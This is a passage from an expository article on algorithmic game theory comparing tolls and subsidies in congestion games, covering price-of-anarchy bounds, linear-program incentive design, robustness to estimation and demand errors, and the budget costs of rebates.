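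No affine atomic game without incentives has a higher ratio. *Computing Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, by Chandan, Paccagnan and colleagues, credits this result to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias. The proof resembles the one for 4/3. Suppose each road's latency equals the number of users on it, and let f and g be that number in the Nash flow and the optimal flow, respectively.

1. No user gains by switching to their route in the optimal flow, where each new road would have f + 1 users. The total latency of the Nash flow is therefore at most the sum of g(f + 1) over all roads.
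2. For whole numbers, g(f + 1) is never more than 5g²/3 + f²/3.
3. Adding up, the Nash total is at most 5/3 of the optimal total plus 1/3 of the Nash total, so the ratio is at most 5/2.

The nonatomic proof uses gf instead of g(f + 1), which gives a bound of 4/3. The extra 1 matters most on roads with only one or two users.

If the network stays fixed while the number of users grows and each one matters less, Nash flows approach those of the nonatomic model. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021, *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*) warn that this can take a very large number of users. The worst-case ratio also stays at 5/2 however many users there are, because a large game can consist of many separate copies of the three-user game.

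### The marginal-cost toll can trap users

With whole users, the delay that one person causes the others on a road is

(f − 1) · (ℓ(f) − ℓ(f − 1)).

If each user pays this amount, switching routes changes their perceived cost by exactly as much as it changes total latency. The optimal flow is therefore always a Nash flow. But so is any other flow whose total latency no user can reduce by switching alone, even if several could reduce it by switching together.

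The toll works in the ten-user example, where it equals (x − 1)/10 and leaves the even split as the only equilibrium. In the three-user game it does harm. The bad flow now costs each user 7, including tolls, while switching back alone would cost 8. Without the toll, users were indifferent between staying and switching, but now they strictly prefer to stay. The toll charges anyone who returns to their own pair for delaying the people already there, although those people should be elsewhere too.

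Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that the price of anarchy for affine latencies is 3 under the marginal-cost toll, compared with 2.5 without a toll. In their example, where every road has latency f and two users start from different places, the toll raises the total latency of the worst Nash flow from 2 to 6.

These totals arise, for instance, if each user can take one direct road or a detour over three roads, the last of which is the other user's direct road. When both take the detour, they share no road, so each has a latency of 3 and pays no toll. A user who switched to the direct road would share it with the other user and face a latency of 2 plus a toll of 1, again a total of 3, so neither gains by switching.

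Rescaling with λ = 1/2 turns the marginal-cost toll into a subsidy of (a + b)/2 on a road with latency af + b, which is half the latency a lone user would face. This subsidy also has a price of anarchy of 3. In the two-user example it pays 1/2 per road, so a user receives three payments for taking the detour and only one for taking the direct road.

Other tolls can also make a chosen flow stable without ruling out worse stable flows. *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games* (Fotakis and Spirakis, 2010) shows how to make any chosen flow a Nash flow when all users share an origin and a destination. The tolls make every route that follows only roads the flow uses a cheapest route.

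Bad Nash flows are harder to rule out when users differ in price sensitivity. Fotakis, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2010) prove in *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* that taxes can make the optimal flow one of the Nash flows when these users start from a single origin. But in some games with parallel roads and linear latencies, no taxes make every Nash flow optimal.

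### The same trade-off between caps and robustness

Ferguson and colleagues extend both of their nonatomic theorems to atomic games. The first is that, under the same cap, the best subsidy does at least as well as the best toll.

Its proof still works because rescaling doesn't depend on how large users are. A user now compares the cost of their current route with the cost another route would have if they joined it, and rescaling still multiplies both by λ. The Nash flows, good and bad, therefore stay the same.

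In the ten-user example, a toll must make road 1 cost more than 1 when six users are on it. Its latency is then 0.6, so the cap has to be above 2/3. A subsidy must bring the cost of road 2 below 0.6, which any cap above 0.4 allows. Both caps are lower than in the nonatomic version, where the toll needs a cap of 1 and the subsidy a cap of 1/2, because the planner only has to get the right whole number of users on each road.

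The second theorem is that tolls are at least as robust as comparable subsidies when price sensitivities are unknown. Its proof is the same as in the nonatomic case and has the same difficulty with the unit of money.

In the ten-user example, the toll is more robust than the subsidy. Suppose ε is 0.05 and everyone turns out to have sensitivity 2. The toll then leaves three users on road 1, which gives a ratio of 1.05. The subsidy of 0.45 makes road 2 seem to cost only 0.1, so at most one user stays on road 1. In the worst Nash flow, all ten users take road 2 and the ratio is 4/3, the same as without any incentive.

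### Computing the best incentives

Since the marginal-cost toll fails, the planner needs another way to choose incentives. Chandan, Paccagnan and colleagues found that the planner can choose network-agnostic incentives by solving a linear program, which means maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve large linear programs quickly.

Let c(f) be the perceived cost of a road with f users, including any incentive. The program chooses c(1), c(2) and so on, together with a number ρ, and makes ρ as large as possible while requiring

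g · ℓ(g) − ρ · f · ℓ(f) + f · c(f) − g · c(f + 1) ≥ 0

for all f and g that add up to at most the number of users. A slightly different inequality covers larger values, where some users must be on the road in both flows. In a Nash flow, the sum of f · c(f) over all roads is at most the sum of g · c(f + 1), because nobody gains by switching. Adding the inequalities therefore shows that optimal total latency is at least ρ times Nash total latency, so the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ.

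Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, explain why an older method, smoothness, falls short here. It assumes that users' costs add up to at least the total latency. Subsidies violate this assumption, and under tolls the method can overstate the price of anarchy. Their corrected version subtracts users' current perceived costs and adds the total latency back, so payments no longer distort the comparison. The bound is exact, because the corresponding linear program also produces a game that reaches it.

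For polynomials, the planner can solve one program for each power of f and combine the results. If a road's latency is 3f + 2, for example, its incentive is three times the one for f plus twice the one for a constant latency of 1. Paccagnan and colleagues obtained these guarantees for polynomials of degree up to 6, of which the first four are:

| Degree | No incentive | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed network-agnostic toll | Best network-agnostic toll | Network-aware taxes |
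|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

The last column comes from taxes that Caragiannis and colleagues designed for affine latencies. *Dynamic taxes for polynomial congestion games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2019) extended them to polynomial latencies of higher degree. For affine latencies, knowing the whole network improves the guarantee by less than 1%.

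No network-agnostic incentive can guarantee a price of anarchy below about 2.012. Suppose all resources have the same latency function f and each user picks one resource from their own list. The planner must then put the same incentive on every resource, which doesn't help users distinguish between them. Games of this kind already have a price of anarchy of about 2.012 without incentives.

All these guarantees also apply to subsidies. Rescaling is even easier than in the nonatomic model, because a road in use always has at least one user. A road with latency f therefore takes at least 1, and a small enough λ turns even a fixed toll on it into a subsidy.

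The linear program can in fact produce a subsidy directly. For a road with latency f, the solution for large games is:

| Users on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost with the subsidy | 1 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.58 |
| Subsidy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Equivalent toll, with λ = 2.012 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.19 |

This subsidy has the best possible guarantee, but if the planner pays nothing on road 2, it doesn't change the outcome in the ten-user example. It only makes road 1 more attractive, so all ten users stay there. If the planner also pays half of every constant latency, the guarantee stays at 2.012, but only eight users remain on road 1 and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.12. Incentives with the same guarantee can therefore perform differently on a particular network.

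Ferguson and colleagues used this method to compare the best capped incentives over all affine atomic games. They report that the subsidy has a better guarantee than the toll at every cap, sometimes by a significant margin. But the gap must close when the cap is large, because the toll in the table never exceeds 1.02 times the road's latency and already guarantees 2.012.

They also took the best toll and the best subsidy, each capped at 0.3 and designed for users with sensitivity 1, and computed what happens if everyone's sensitivity is higher. The subsidy remains better for small errors, but its guarantee worsens much faster than the toll's as the error grows.

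### What no efficient method can improve

In atomic games, finding the optimal flow is hard even for a planner who knows the whole network and can assign every user a route. Paccagnan and Gairing prove that, for affine latencies, it is NP-hard to guarantee a total latency within any factor below 2 of the optimum, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. They also prove that taxes can match this limit. A planner restricted to polynomial-time algorithms therefore loses nothing in the worst case by taxing users and letting them choose their own routes.

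The limit for a general latency function ℓ is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x)),

where P is random traffic with a Poisson distribution and mean x, and E denotes the average. It measures how much total latency on a road rises if traffic fluctuates randomly instead of staying at x. For ℓ(f) = af + b, the ratio is 1 + a/(ax + b), which is largest at x = 1. For higher degrees, the limits are the numbers in the last column of the table of guarantees.

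The taxes use the same random traffic:

1. The planner imagines that users can split themselves among several routes and replaces each road's total latency with its average under Poisson traffic. Minimising the sum is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Let v be the resulting average traffic on a road.
2. The planner sets a tax based on v that keeps the total latency of every Nash flow at or below this minimum. For affine latencies, a fixed tax of av is enough. It equals the nonatomic marginal-cost toll at traffic v.
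3. The optimal flow is also a candidate in the imagined problem, and random fluctuations raise its total latency by at most the factor above. The minimum, and therefore every Nash flow, is within that factor of the optimum.

In the ten-user example, v is 4.5 on road 1, so the tax there is 0.45, which produces the even split. A subsidy of 0.45 on road 2 does the same. In general, rescaling turns the taxes into subsidies with the same guarantee, so subsidies also match the best efficient algorithm. The guarantee also holds for users who never settle on one route, as long as their choices do about as well on average as their best single route would have.

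The factor of 2 requires roads where one user greatly affects travel time. If a single user causes at most a fraction q of the travel time on an otherwise empty road, the limit falls to 1 + q. With q = 0.01, taxes or subsidies guarantee total latency within 1% of the optimum. Paccagnan and Gairing find that common test networks for road traffic have limits close to 1. Their hardness proof uses general congestion games, and they leave open whether it extends to routes through a road network.

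*Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) extends the analysis to users who take up different amounts of room, such as lorries and cars. An intervention is fair if it treats identical users identically. No fair intervention can bring the price of anarchy below a certain factor, however much computation the planner uses, and a tax achieves that factor.

### How fragile are the worst cases?

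The bad flow in the three-user game is stable only because users don't switch when they would be no better off. If one user returns to their own pair, at no extra cost, each of the others then gains by doing the same, and the group reaches the optimal flow.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that this indifference holds generally under network-agnostic tolls, including no toll, when latency functions are convex and nondecreasing. In any game that reaches the price of anarchy for its class, every user is indifferent between their route in the worst Nash flow and their route in the optimal flow.

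The proof uses a linear program that searches for the worst game. Each user contributes one constraint, which requires that they don't gain by switching to their route in the optimal flow. If a constraint had slack, changing it slightly wouldn't affect the worst ratio. Hill and colleagues show that changing any of these constraints would affect the ratio, so none can have slack.

They also measure how strongly users prefer a Nash flow. To compute the stability margin S, they add up how much each user's perceived cost would rise if that user alone switched to their route in the optimal flow, then divide the sum by total latency. For affine latencies without tolls, they cite an earlier formula showing that the ratio is at most 5/(2 + 3S). This limit is 2.17 when S is 0.1, and when S is 1 the Nash flow must be optimal. Their linear program extends such limits to games with tolls and improves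 on the earlier formula in some polynomial games.

Hill and colleagues conclude that the worst cases require fine-tuning and are probably rare, and that users might avoid them by choosing randomly among equally good routes. But users can strictly prefer to stay in flows that are almost as bad. If the B resources in the three-user game are 10% slower, each user has a latency of 5.1 in the bad flow and would have 5.2 after switching alone. The total latency of this flow is 2.43 times the optimum. Under the marginal-cost toll, the worst case, with a ratio of 3, is fragile, but users strictly prefer to stay in a flow with a ratio of 2.5.

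The theorem covers only tolls, but rescaling extends it to the equivalent subsidies, because users who are indifferent between two costs remain indifferent when both shrink by the same factor. When the costs differ, rescaling also shrinks the difference. With λ = 1/2, the extra cost of leaving the bad flow under the marginal-cost toll falls from 1 to 1/2, so a smaller incentive would get users to leave it.

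Small differences between guarantees, such as 2.012 versus 2, are therefore a weak reason to choose one incentive over another for a particular network. The advantage of subsidies under a shared cap is better supported, because a rescaled toll performs exactly like the original in every game, not only in the worst one.

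## What must the planner know about the roads?

With affine latencies af + b, a planner needs to know less to pay the right subsidy than to charge the right toll. The marginal-cost toll is af, so the planner must know how much traffic slows the road and adjust the toll whenever traffic changes. The equivalent subsidy, b/2, is fixed and depends only on the road's travel time when empty. Anyone can measure that by driving the road at night, though errors in the measurement can do serious harm.

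### When demand changes

Suppose the traffic in Pigou's network is r instead of 1. The optimal flow sends everybody along road 1 until it carries 1/2, and any further traffic along road 2. A subsidy of 1/2 lowers the perceived cost of road 2 to 1/2, so drivers start using it exactly when road 1 carries 1/2. The subsidy thus produces the optimal flow at every level of demand, and so does the toll of x on road 1.

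A fixed toll can be inefficient if the planner misjudges demand. In an example from *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, the planner expects demand of r = 1/4 and fixes the toll on road 1 at its marginal-cost level, 1/4. If r is actually 1, three quarters of the traffic uses road 1 and total latency is 13/16, about 8% above the optimum. A fixed toll of 1/2 would have been optimal at every level of demand.

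The first toll fails because road 2 is empty at the expected demand. On parallel affine roads, 2af + b has the same value m on every road that the optimal flow uses, so the marginal-cost toll on those roads is (m − b)/2, which is a uniform charge of m/2 minus the subsidy b/2. Fixing the toll at that level does no harm unless demand rises so far that drivers should start using another road. The marginal-cost toll on an empty road is zero, but the road would need a subsidy to attract drivers when they should start using it.

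Too high a fixed toll can do much more damage. Brown and Marden, in *Studies on Robust Social Influence Mechanisms*, put a toll of 1 on the link in Braess's network. With one unit of traffic, this keeps everybody off the link and produces the optimal flow. When traffic is light, however, drivers should all use the link, and the toll still keeps them off it:

| Traffic | Travel time with a toll of 1 on the link | Travel time in the optimal flow | Ratio |
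|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.2 | 5.25 |

With a toll of 1 on the link, the ratio grows without limit as traffic falls, although it never exceeds 4/3 without a toll. A toll of 1/2 on the link would be right at every level of demand, as would subsidies of 1/2 on the two slow roads. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* also recommends a toll of 1 here, but its theorem gives 1/2.

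That theorem covers latency functions of the form t + ax^p, where p is the same for every road but t and a can vary. Rescaling the marginal-cost toll with λ = 1/(p + 1) then gives a fixed subsidy of pt/(p + 1), which produces the optimal flow at every level of demand. For p = 4, the usual choice for real roads, the planner pays drivers 80% of the empty-road travel time and doesn't need to know a. Fixed tolls can also produce the optimal flow at every level of demand in any network without loops, but the planner has to know the network's layout to set them.

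This simplicity disappears when the exponents differ. If two roads have latencies x² and y, the optimal flow satisfies 3x² = 2y, and the toll on the first road has to be x²/2. This is 0.5 when total traffic is 2.5 and 2 when it is 8, so no fixed payment or charge is right for both traffic levels. In a network with polynomials of degree up to p, the rescaled subsidy for a term ax^k is (p − k)/(p + 1) times that term. This subsidy varies with traffic, and the planner has to know every coefficient except those of x^p to set it. The marginal-cost toll requires every coefficient except the constants, so for general polynomials the two incentives need about the same amount of information.

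### When the estimates are wrong

The toll af doesn't depend on b, and the subsidy b/2 doesn't depend on a, so each is unaffected by one kind of error. The next table shows what happens in Pigou's network when the planner misjudges road 1's slope a or road 2's fixed travel time b, both of which are actually 1. The total latency is 1 without incentives, and the lowest possible is 0.75.

| Planner's error | Total latency, toll | Total latency, subsidy |
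|---|---|---|
| b 20% too high or too low | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| b 50% too high or too low | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| a 20% too high | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| a 20% too low | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| a 50% too high | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| a 50% too low | 0.778 | 0.750 |

For small errors, misjudging b raises total latency under the subsidy about four times as much as misjudging a by the same percentage raises it under the toll. Even so, a 20% error raises total latency by little more than 1%.

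Errors in b, the travel time on an empty road, matter more on long roads with little congestion. Suppose that two roads have latencies 10 + x and 10 + y and share one unit of traffic. Without subsidies, selfish drivers split evenly, which gives the optimal total latency of 10.5. Now suppose the planner pays drivers a subsidy of b/2 but overestimates b on the first road by 20%. Drivers get 6 for using the first road and 5 for using the second, so they all take the first, and total latency rises to 11. By comparison, a toll based on a 20% overestimate of the first road's slope raises total latency only to 10.501. The planner can measure b easily but has to measure it accurately, because a small percentage of a long travel time can exceed all the delay that congestion causes.

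Roads can also change after the planner has measured them correctly. If an accident doubles the latency of Pigou's road 1 to 2x, the subsidy still produces the optimal flow, with a total latency of 0.875, while the toll of x gives 0.889. If roadworks instead raise road 2's latency from 1 to 1.2, the toll still produces the optimal flow, with a total latency of 0.84, while the subsidy gives 0.85.

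A planner could avoid estimating a by measuring the current travel time on each road and charging the excess over the empty-road time. With an estimate b̃ of the empty-road time, the toll is ℓ − b̃ and drivers perceive a cost of 2ℓ − b̃. This is twice their perceived cost under the subsidy, ℓ − b̃/2, so the toll and the subsidy produce the same traffic even when b̃ is wrong. How robust an incentive is to estimation errors therefore depends more on which quantity the planner has to estimate than on whether drivers pay or get paid.

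Information about roads can also help a planner more than information about drivers. In *Value of Information in Incentive Design*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden study two parallel roads with affine latencies and tolls of the form kaf, where the planner chooses k. The most sensitive driver cares ten times as much about money as the least sensitive. If the planner knows only the highest and lowest sensitivities, the best toll guarantees a price of anarchy of about 1.18. Learning the average sensitivity improves the guarantee to 1.14, and learning the whole distribution needn't improve it further. If the planner instead learns the latency functions of the two roads, the guarantee improves to 1.09. But a planner who knows the roads and nothing about the drivers may do no better than 1.33, the price of anarchy without a toll.

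### Errors with a finite number of users

In *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games*, Chiu and Ferguson (2025) study planners who compute tolls from slightly wrong latency functions in atomic games. They prove that in any given game, sufficiently small errors never create new Nash flows, so the price of anarchy can't rise. If a flow isn't a Nash flow under the intended tolls, some user gains by switching, and still gains after a small enough change in the tolls. Because there are finitely many flows, a single error bound works for all of them.

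The proof also works for subsidies because it doesn't depend on the sign of the payments. In the ten-user version of Pigou's network, any subsidy between 0.4 and 0.5 on road 2 leaves the even split as the only Nash flow, so a subsidy of 0.45 still works with errors of up to about 11%. A toll on road 1 works if it is between 2/3 of the road's latency and the full latency, so a toll of 5/6 of the latency still works with errors of almost 20%. The theorem doesn't give the size of the safe margin in general. In nonatomic games there may be no margin, since even a tiny error can shift a little traffic.

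For larger errors, Chiu and Ferguson extend the linear program that finds the worst atomic game. Their version includes both the true coefficients and the planner's estimates, and requires each estimate to be within a chosen percentage of the true value. Its solution is the exact worst-case price of anarchy for that level of error. Paccagnan and colleagues designed the best fixed toll and the best traffic-dependent toll for accurate estimates. For affine latencies, Chiu and Ferguson find that the traffic-dependent toll is less robust to errors than the fixed one.

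They also simulated errors on a simplified road network of Sioux Falls, in which 15 users travel between the same two places by five routes made up of ten roads. Each road's latency is a constant plus a multiple of x⁴, with coefficients that they estimated from public data. For each error level, they drew 200 sets of tolls, changing every coefficient by a random percentage up to that level:

| Largest error | Toll sets that created new Nash flows | Average price of anarchy | Highest price of anarchy |
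|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 8% | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 30.5% | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 51.5% | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 1.31 | 1.58 |

New Nash flows soon became common, but the average outcome hardly worsened. An unlucky set of errors did much more harm. Sioux Falls is only one small network, and the tolls weren't the best ones for it even without errors, because they come from a worst-case analysis of all such games.

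The paper is about tolls and doesn't systematically compare them with subsidies. But in one computation for affine latencies, Chiu and Ferguson rescale the best toll by different values of λ. The most robust version has λ = 1, which gives the smallest toll that never pays anyone. Larger tolls are less robust, as are versions with a smaller λ, including subsidies.

This differs from the result for unknown price sensitivity, where larger tolls are always at least as robust, probably because the extra term in a rescaled incentive, (λ − 1)ℓ, uses the planner's estimate of the latency and is zero only when λ = 1. Very large tolls make drivers follow the planner's estimates instead of actual travel times. In Pigou's network, the universal toll with κ = 10 gives a total latency of 0.751 when the estimates are right and 0.764 when b is 20% too high. That error doesn't affect the ordinary marginal-cost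 toll.

### Incentives that make traffic worse

An incentive can increase total latency even if the planner knows every latency function exactly. Brown and Marden prove that this is unavoidable for fixed tolls that the planner sets road by road, even if all drivers are identical. The only such toll that never does harm is zero. Their proof uses small networks in which selfish drivers already split optimally:

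1. As with large subsidies, the toll on a sum of latency functions must be the sum of the tolls, because two roads joined end to end are equivalent to one longer road.
2. Two parallel roads have latencies x^p and 2x^p. Drivers again split optimally, so the two tolls must be equal. By the first step, the second toll is also twice the first, so both are zero.
3. A road with any other latency function runs alongside one with a much steeper power of x, which has no toll. With suitable numbers, any positive toll on the first road pushes drivers onto a road where they cause more delay.

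This result does not apply to subsidies when latencies are affine, because the fixed payment b/2 produces optimal routing in every affine network when drivers have sensitivity 1. This is the clearest informational advantage of subsidies over tolls.

Both incentives can raise total latency if some drivers ignore money. Brown and Marden's *Avoiding Perverse Incentives in Affine Congestion Games* gives an example. Half a unit of traffic from one origin can take road 1, with latency x + 1, or road 2, with latency x. One unit from another origin can take road 2 or road 3, which always takes 1. Without incentives, road 2 fills up until it also takes 1, and total latency is 1.5. Now suppose the planner charges the marginal-cost toll and only the first group responds. That group moves to road 1, where each trip takes 1.5. The second group fills the space left on road 2, where each trip still takes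 1, so total latency rises to 1.75. The subsidy b/2 has the same effect.

The same can happen with a single origin. Brown and Marden place a road that always takes 3 alongside Braess's network and send two units of traffic through. If half the drivers ignore the marginal-cost toll, total latency rises from 4 to 5. Those drivers all take the link, which congests both of the original routes, and the others switch to the slow road.

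To measure this risk, they define a perversity index, the highest possible ratio of total latency with an incentive to total latency without it. Their theorem that every useful network-agnostic toll must harm some network assumes that price sensitivities can be arbitrarily close to zero. On parallel affine roads, the planner can avoid harm by charging af/S_U, which treats every driver as being as sensitive as the most sensitive one. For sensitivities from 1/2 to 2, this toll is af/2 and guarantees a price of anarchy of 1.164. The largest subsidy of the form kb that also avoids harm is b/4, which guarantees 1.225.

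### Using predictions of demand

Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, study how a planner can benefit from a demand forecast without losing too much when it is wrong. They consider parallel roads with affine costs and allow the planner only to raise a road's cost. Unlike most research on tolls, they count these increases as part of the total cost.

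Their mechanism works as follows:

1. The planner computes the optimal flow for the predicted demand and notes the travel time L on the slowest road in use.
2. Each quicker road remains free as long as it carries no more than its optimal traffic.
3. Once traffic exceeds that amount, the planner charges everyone on the road enough to raise its cost to just over L, until congestion alone makes it that slow.

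If the predicted demand is right, traffic is optimal and nobody pays, because the threat of the charge is enough to steer users. If demand is lower than predicted, the total cost is at most 4/3 of the optimum. If demand is higher, it is at most twice the optimum, and no mechanism that is optimal for correct predictions can guarantee less.

The factor of 2 arises when the roads have latencies x and almost 2y + 2, and the predicted demand is 1. Nearly all drivers should take the first road, with a travel time of about 1, and a few should take the second, with a travel time of almost 2. To keep those few on the second road, the planner must threaten a charge that would raise the total cost of the first road, time plus money, to almost 2. If demand is slightly higher than predicted, everybody on the first road may have to pay the charge. Travel times are still almost optimal, so nearly all of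 the loss is the money drivers pay. If payments don't count and drivers are identical, the planner needs no forecast here, since the toll af and the subsidy b/2 are each right at every level of demand.

The charge starts abruptly, so a small forecasting error can greatly increase delays. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore also propose a version with a higher threatened charge, which sends moderate amounts of unexpected traffic to the slower roads before any charge begins. The guarantee then worsens gradually as the error grows, up to a level of error that the planner chooses in advance.

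Predictions help less in general congestion games. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) considers polynomial latencies of degree up to d and lets the planner choose a number c between 1 and d + 1 to express confidence in the forecast. Some Nash flow then has a cost of at most (d + 1)/c times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most c(d + 1) times the optimum if it is wrong. With d = 4 and full confidence (c = 5), these factors are 1 and 25. Doing nothing guarantees a factor of 2.151 in the nonatomic model, so the planner would need good reason to trust the forecast.

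These guarantees cover only the best Nash flow. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that if a mechanism makes every Nash flow optimal when the forecast is correct, there is no general limit on the loss when the forecast is wrong. In nonatomic games other than those on networks with one origin and one destination, a mechanism that makes at least the best Nash flow optimal for a correct forecast can lose its whole advantage after an arbitrarily small forecast error.

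If demand is steady, the planner can learn from drivers' responses instead of relying on estimates. Brown and Marden describe a method that needs no knowledge of the latency functions, provided all drivers have sensitivity 1. The planner sets tolls, observes the resulting Nash flow, adjusts the tolls, and repeats until traffic reaches the desired pattern. They note that the method may be too slow if conditions change quickly.

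## Who pays, and how much money changes hands?

A toll and a subsidy that produce the same traffic can leave drivers with very different costs. In Pigou's network, each driver's total cost in time and money is 1 under the marginal-cost toll, the same as without any incentive. The equivalent subsidy of 1/2 on road 2 reduces each driver's total to 1/2. Drivers on road 1 spend 1/2 in time, and drivers on road 2 spend 1 in time and receive 1/2 in money.

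The planner can also charge a toll of 1/4 on road 1 and pay a subsidy of 1/4 on road 2. The two prices still differ by 1/2, so traffic divides evenly and the toll revenue covers the subsidy.

| Incentive | Each driver bears | Planner collects | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toll of x on road 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Subsidy of 1/2 on road 2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Toll of 1/4 on road 1, subsidy of 1/4 on road 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

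In every row, the drivers' costs minus the planner's receipts equal total latency. Better routing reduces total latency by 1/4. Under the toll, the planner keeps all of this saving. Under the subsidy, drivers get the saving plus another 1/4 from the planner. If the planner refunds the toll equally to all drivers, or taxes them equally to fund the subsidy, each driver's net cost is 3/4.

The toll collects as much as the subsidy pays out here only because half the drivers use each road. If the latency of road 1 is x⁴, the optimal flow puts about two thirds of the drivers on it. The toll then collects 0.53, while the subsidy costs 0.27 because only the remaining third of drivers receive it.

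### A lower cap can mean larger payments

In affine networks, the subsidy b/2 needs a cap only half as high as the marginal-cost toll does, but the total payments aren't necessarily smaller.

Suppose that all drivers in Pigou's network must first cross a bridge that always takes 10. Traffic doesn't slow the bridge, so its marginal-cost toll is zero, and the planner still collects 0.25 in total. Under the subsidy b/2, the planner pays every driver 5 for crossing the bridge and half of them another 1/2 for using road 2. The total is 5.25, or 21 times what the toll collects. The 5 per driver doesn't affect anyone's route, since nobody can avoid the bridge. A planner who knows the layout would pay nothing there and spend 0.25, but a network-agnostic planner can't tell the bridge from a slow road that drivers need an incentive to take.

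Whether tolls or subsidies transfer more money depends on how congested the roads are. For latencies of the form t + ax^p, the marginal-cost toll on a trip is p times the delay that congestion adds to it, and the equivalent subsidy is p/(p + 1) times the trip's empty-road time. Suppose p = 4 and a trip takes an hour on empty roads. If congestion adds 6 minutes in the optimal flow, the toll is worth 24 minutes of travel time and the subsidy 48. If congestion adds 30 minutes, the toll is worth 2 hours and the subsidy is still worth 48 minutes. For p = 4, the subsidy is smaller than the toll whenever congestion adds more than a fifth to the empty-road time.

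### Weighing rebates against the time they save

A planner who pays subsidies usually has to raise the money, so Maillé and Stier-Moses include the cost of rebates in the planner's objective. They had in mind a city that rewards commuters for switching from cars to public transport. They mention a 2008 proposal to make New York's public transport free and pay for it with congestion charges.

In their model, the city announces a rebate for each road or mode of transport, and travellers settle into a Nash flow. The city then adds up the travellers' costs after rebates and w times the money it pays out. This is the same as

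total latency + (w − 1) · total rebates.

The weight w measures how reluctant the city is to spend. If raising $1 in taxes costs the economy $1.30, w could be 1.3. At w = 1, only travel time matters. As w grows, the city stops offering rebates. If w is below 1, the city would rather spend its own money than have travellers bear any cost, so it repays each trip in full.

In Pigou's network, a rebate of s on road 2 attracts a share s of the traffic. Every driver then bears 1 − s and the city pays out s², so its objective is 1 − s + ws². The best rebate is 1/(2w):

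| w | Rebate on road 2 | Total paid out | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.891 |

At w = 2, the city spends a quarter as much as at w = 1 and still achieves three quarters of the time saving. The first drivers to switch save the most time and need the smallest rebate. If the city raises the rebate, it also has to pay the higher amount to drivers who would have switched for less.

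For any number of parallel roads with affine latencies and w above 1, Maillé and Stier-Moses give a fast way to compute the best rebates:

1. Work out L(z), the travel time that all drivers would have if z units of traffic settled into a Nash flow without rebates.
2. If the actual traffic is r, compute D = L(r − r/w). This is the travel time that would result if a fraction 1/w of the drivers stayed at home.
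3. On every road whose empty travel time b is above D, offer a rebate of (b − D)/2. Offer nothing on the others.

As w falls toward 1, D falls to the travel time of the quickest road when empty. The rebate on each road is then half the extra time it takes, when empty, compared with the quickest road. In the bridge example, the two routes take 10 + x and 11, so the rebate is 0 on the first and (11 − 10)/2 = 1/2 on the second. Unlike b/2, this formula pays nothing for the bridge, but using it requires knowing the other roads and the demand.

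Fewer than a fraction 1/w of drivers ever receive a rebate. Maillé and Stier-Moses also prove that total latency under the best rebates is at most

4w/(3w + 1)

times the optimum. This is 1 at w = 1 and 1.143 at w = 2, and it approaches the usual 4/3 as w grows.

The worst case at w = 2 has one road with latency x and another that always takes 1/2. Selfish drivers split evenly, although only a quarter should use the first road. A small rebate s on the second road would lower every driver's cost by s, but half the drivers already use that road and would collect the rebate without switching. The city counts payments double, so they come to s + 2s², slightly more than the drivers gain, and it offers no rebate. In Pigou's network nobody uses road 2 without a rebate, so only drivers who switch collect it. Rebates there reduce the city's combined cost by a fraction 1/(4w), and Maillé and Stier-Moses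 show that no other network of parallel affine roads allows a larger reduction.

Subsidies can be expensive when users share fixed costs instead of slowing each other down. *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies* (Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2011) studies how a planner can get selfish users to accept an efficient network by subsidising some of its links. Suppose four houses stand in a line from a power station. Each link costs 1, and the houses that use it share its cost equally. The farthest house uses all four links and pays 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.08. It would rather build its own direct line for slightly more than 1, which would raise the total cost of the network.

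To prevent this at the lowest cost, the planner pays for all of the last link, which the farthest house would otherwise pay for alone, and a sixth of the link before it. This comes to 1.17, or 29% of the cost of the network. With many houses in the line, the share rises to 1/e, about 37%. The direct line would add very little to the total cost, so a planner who counts the subsidy as a cost might let the farthest house build it.

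### When drivers don't get the toll back

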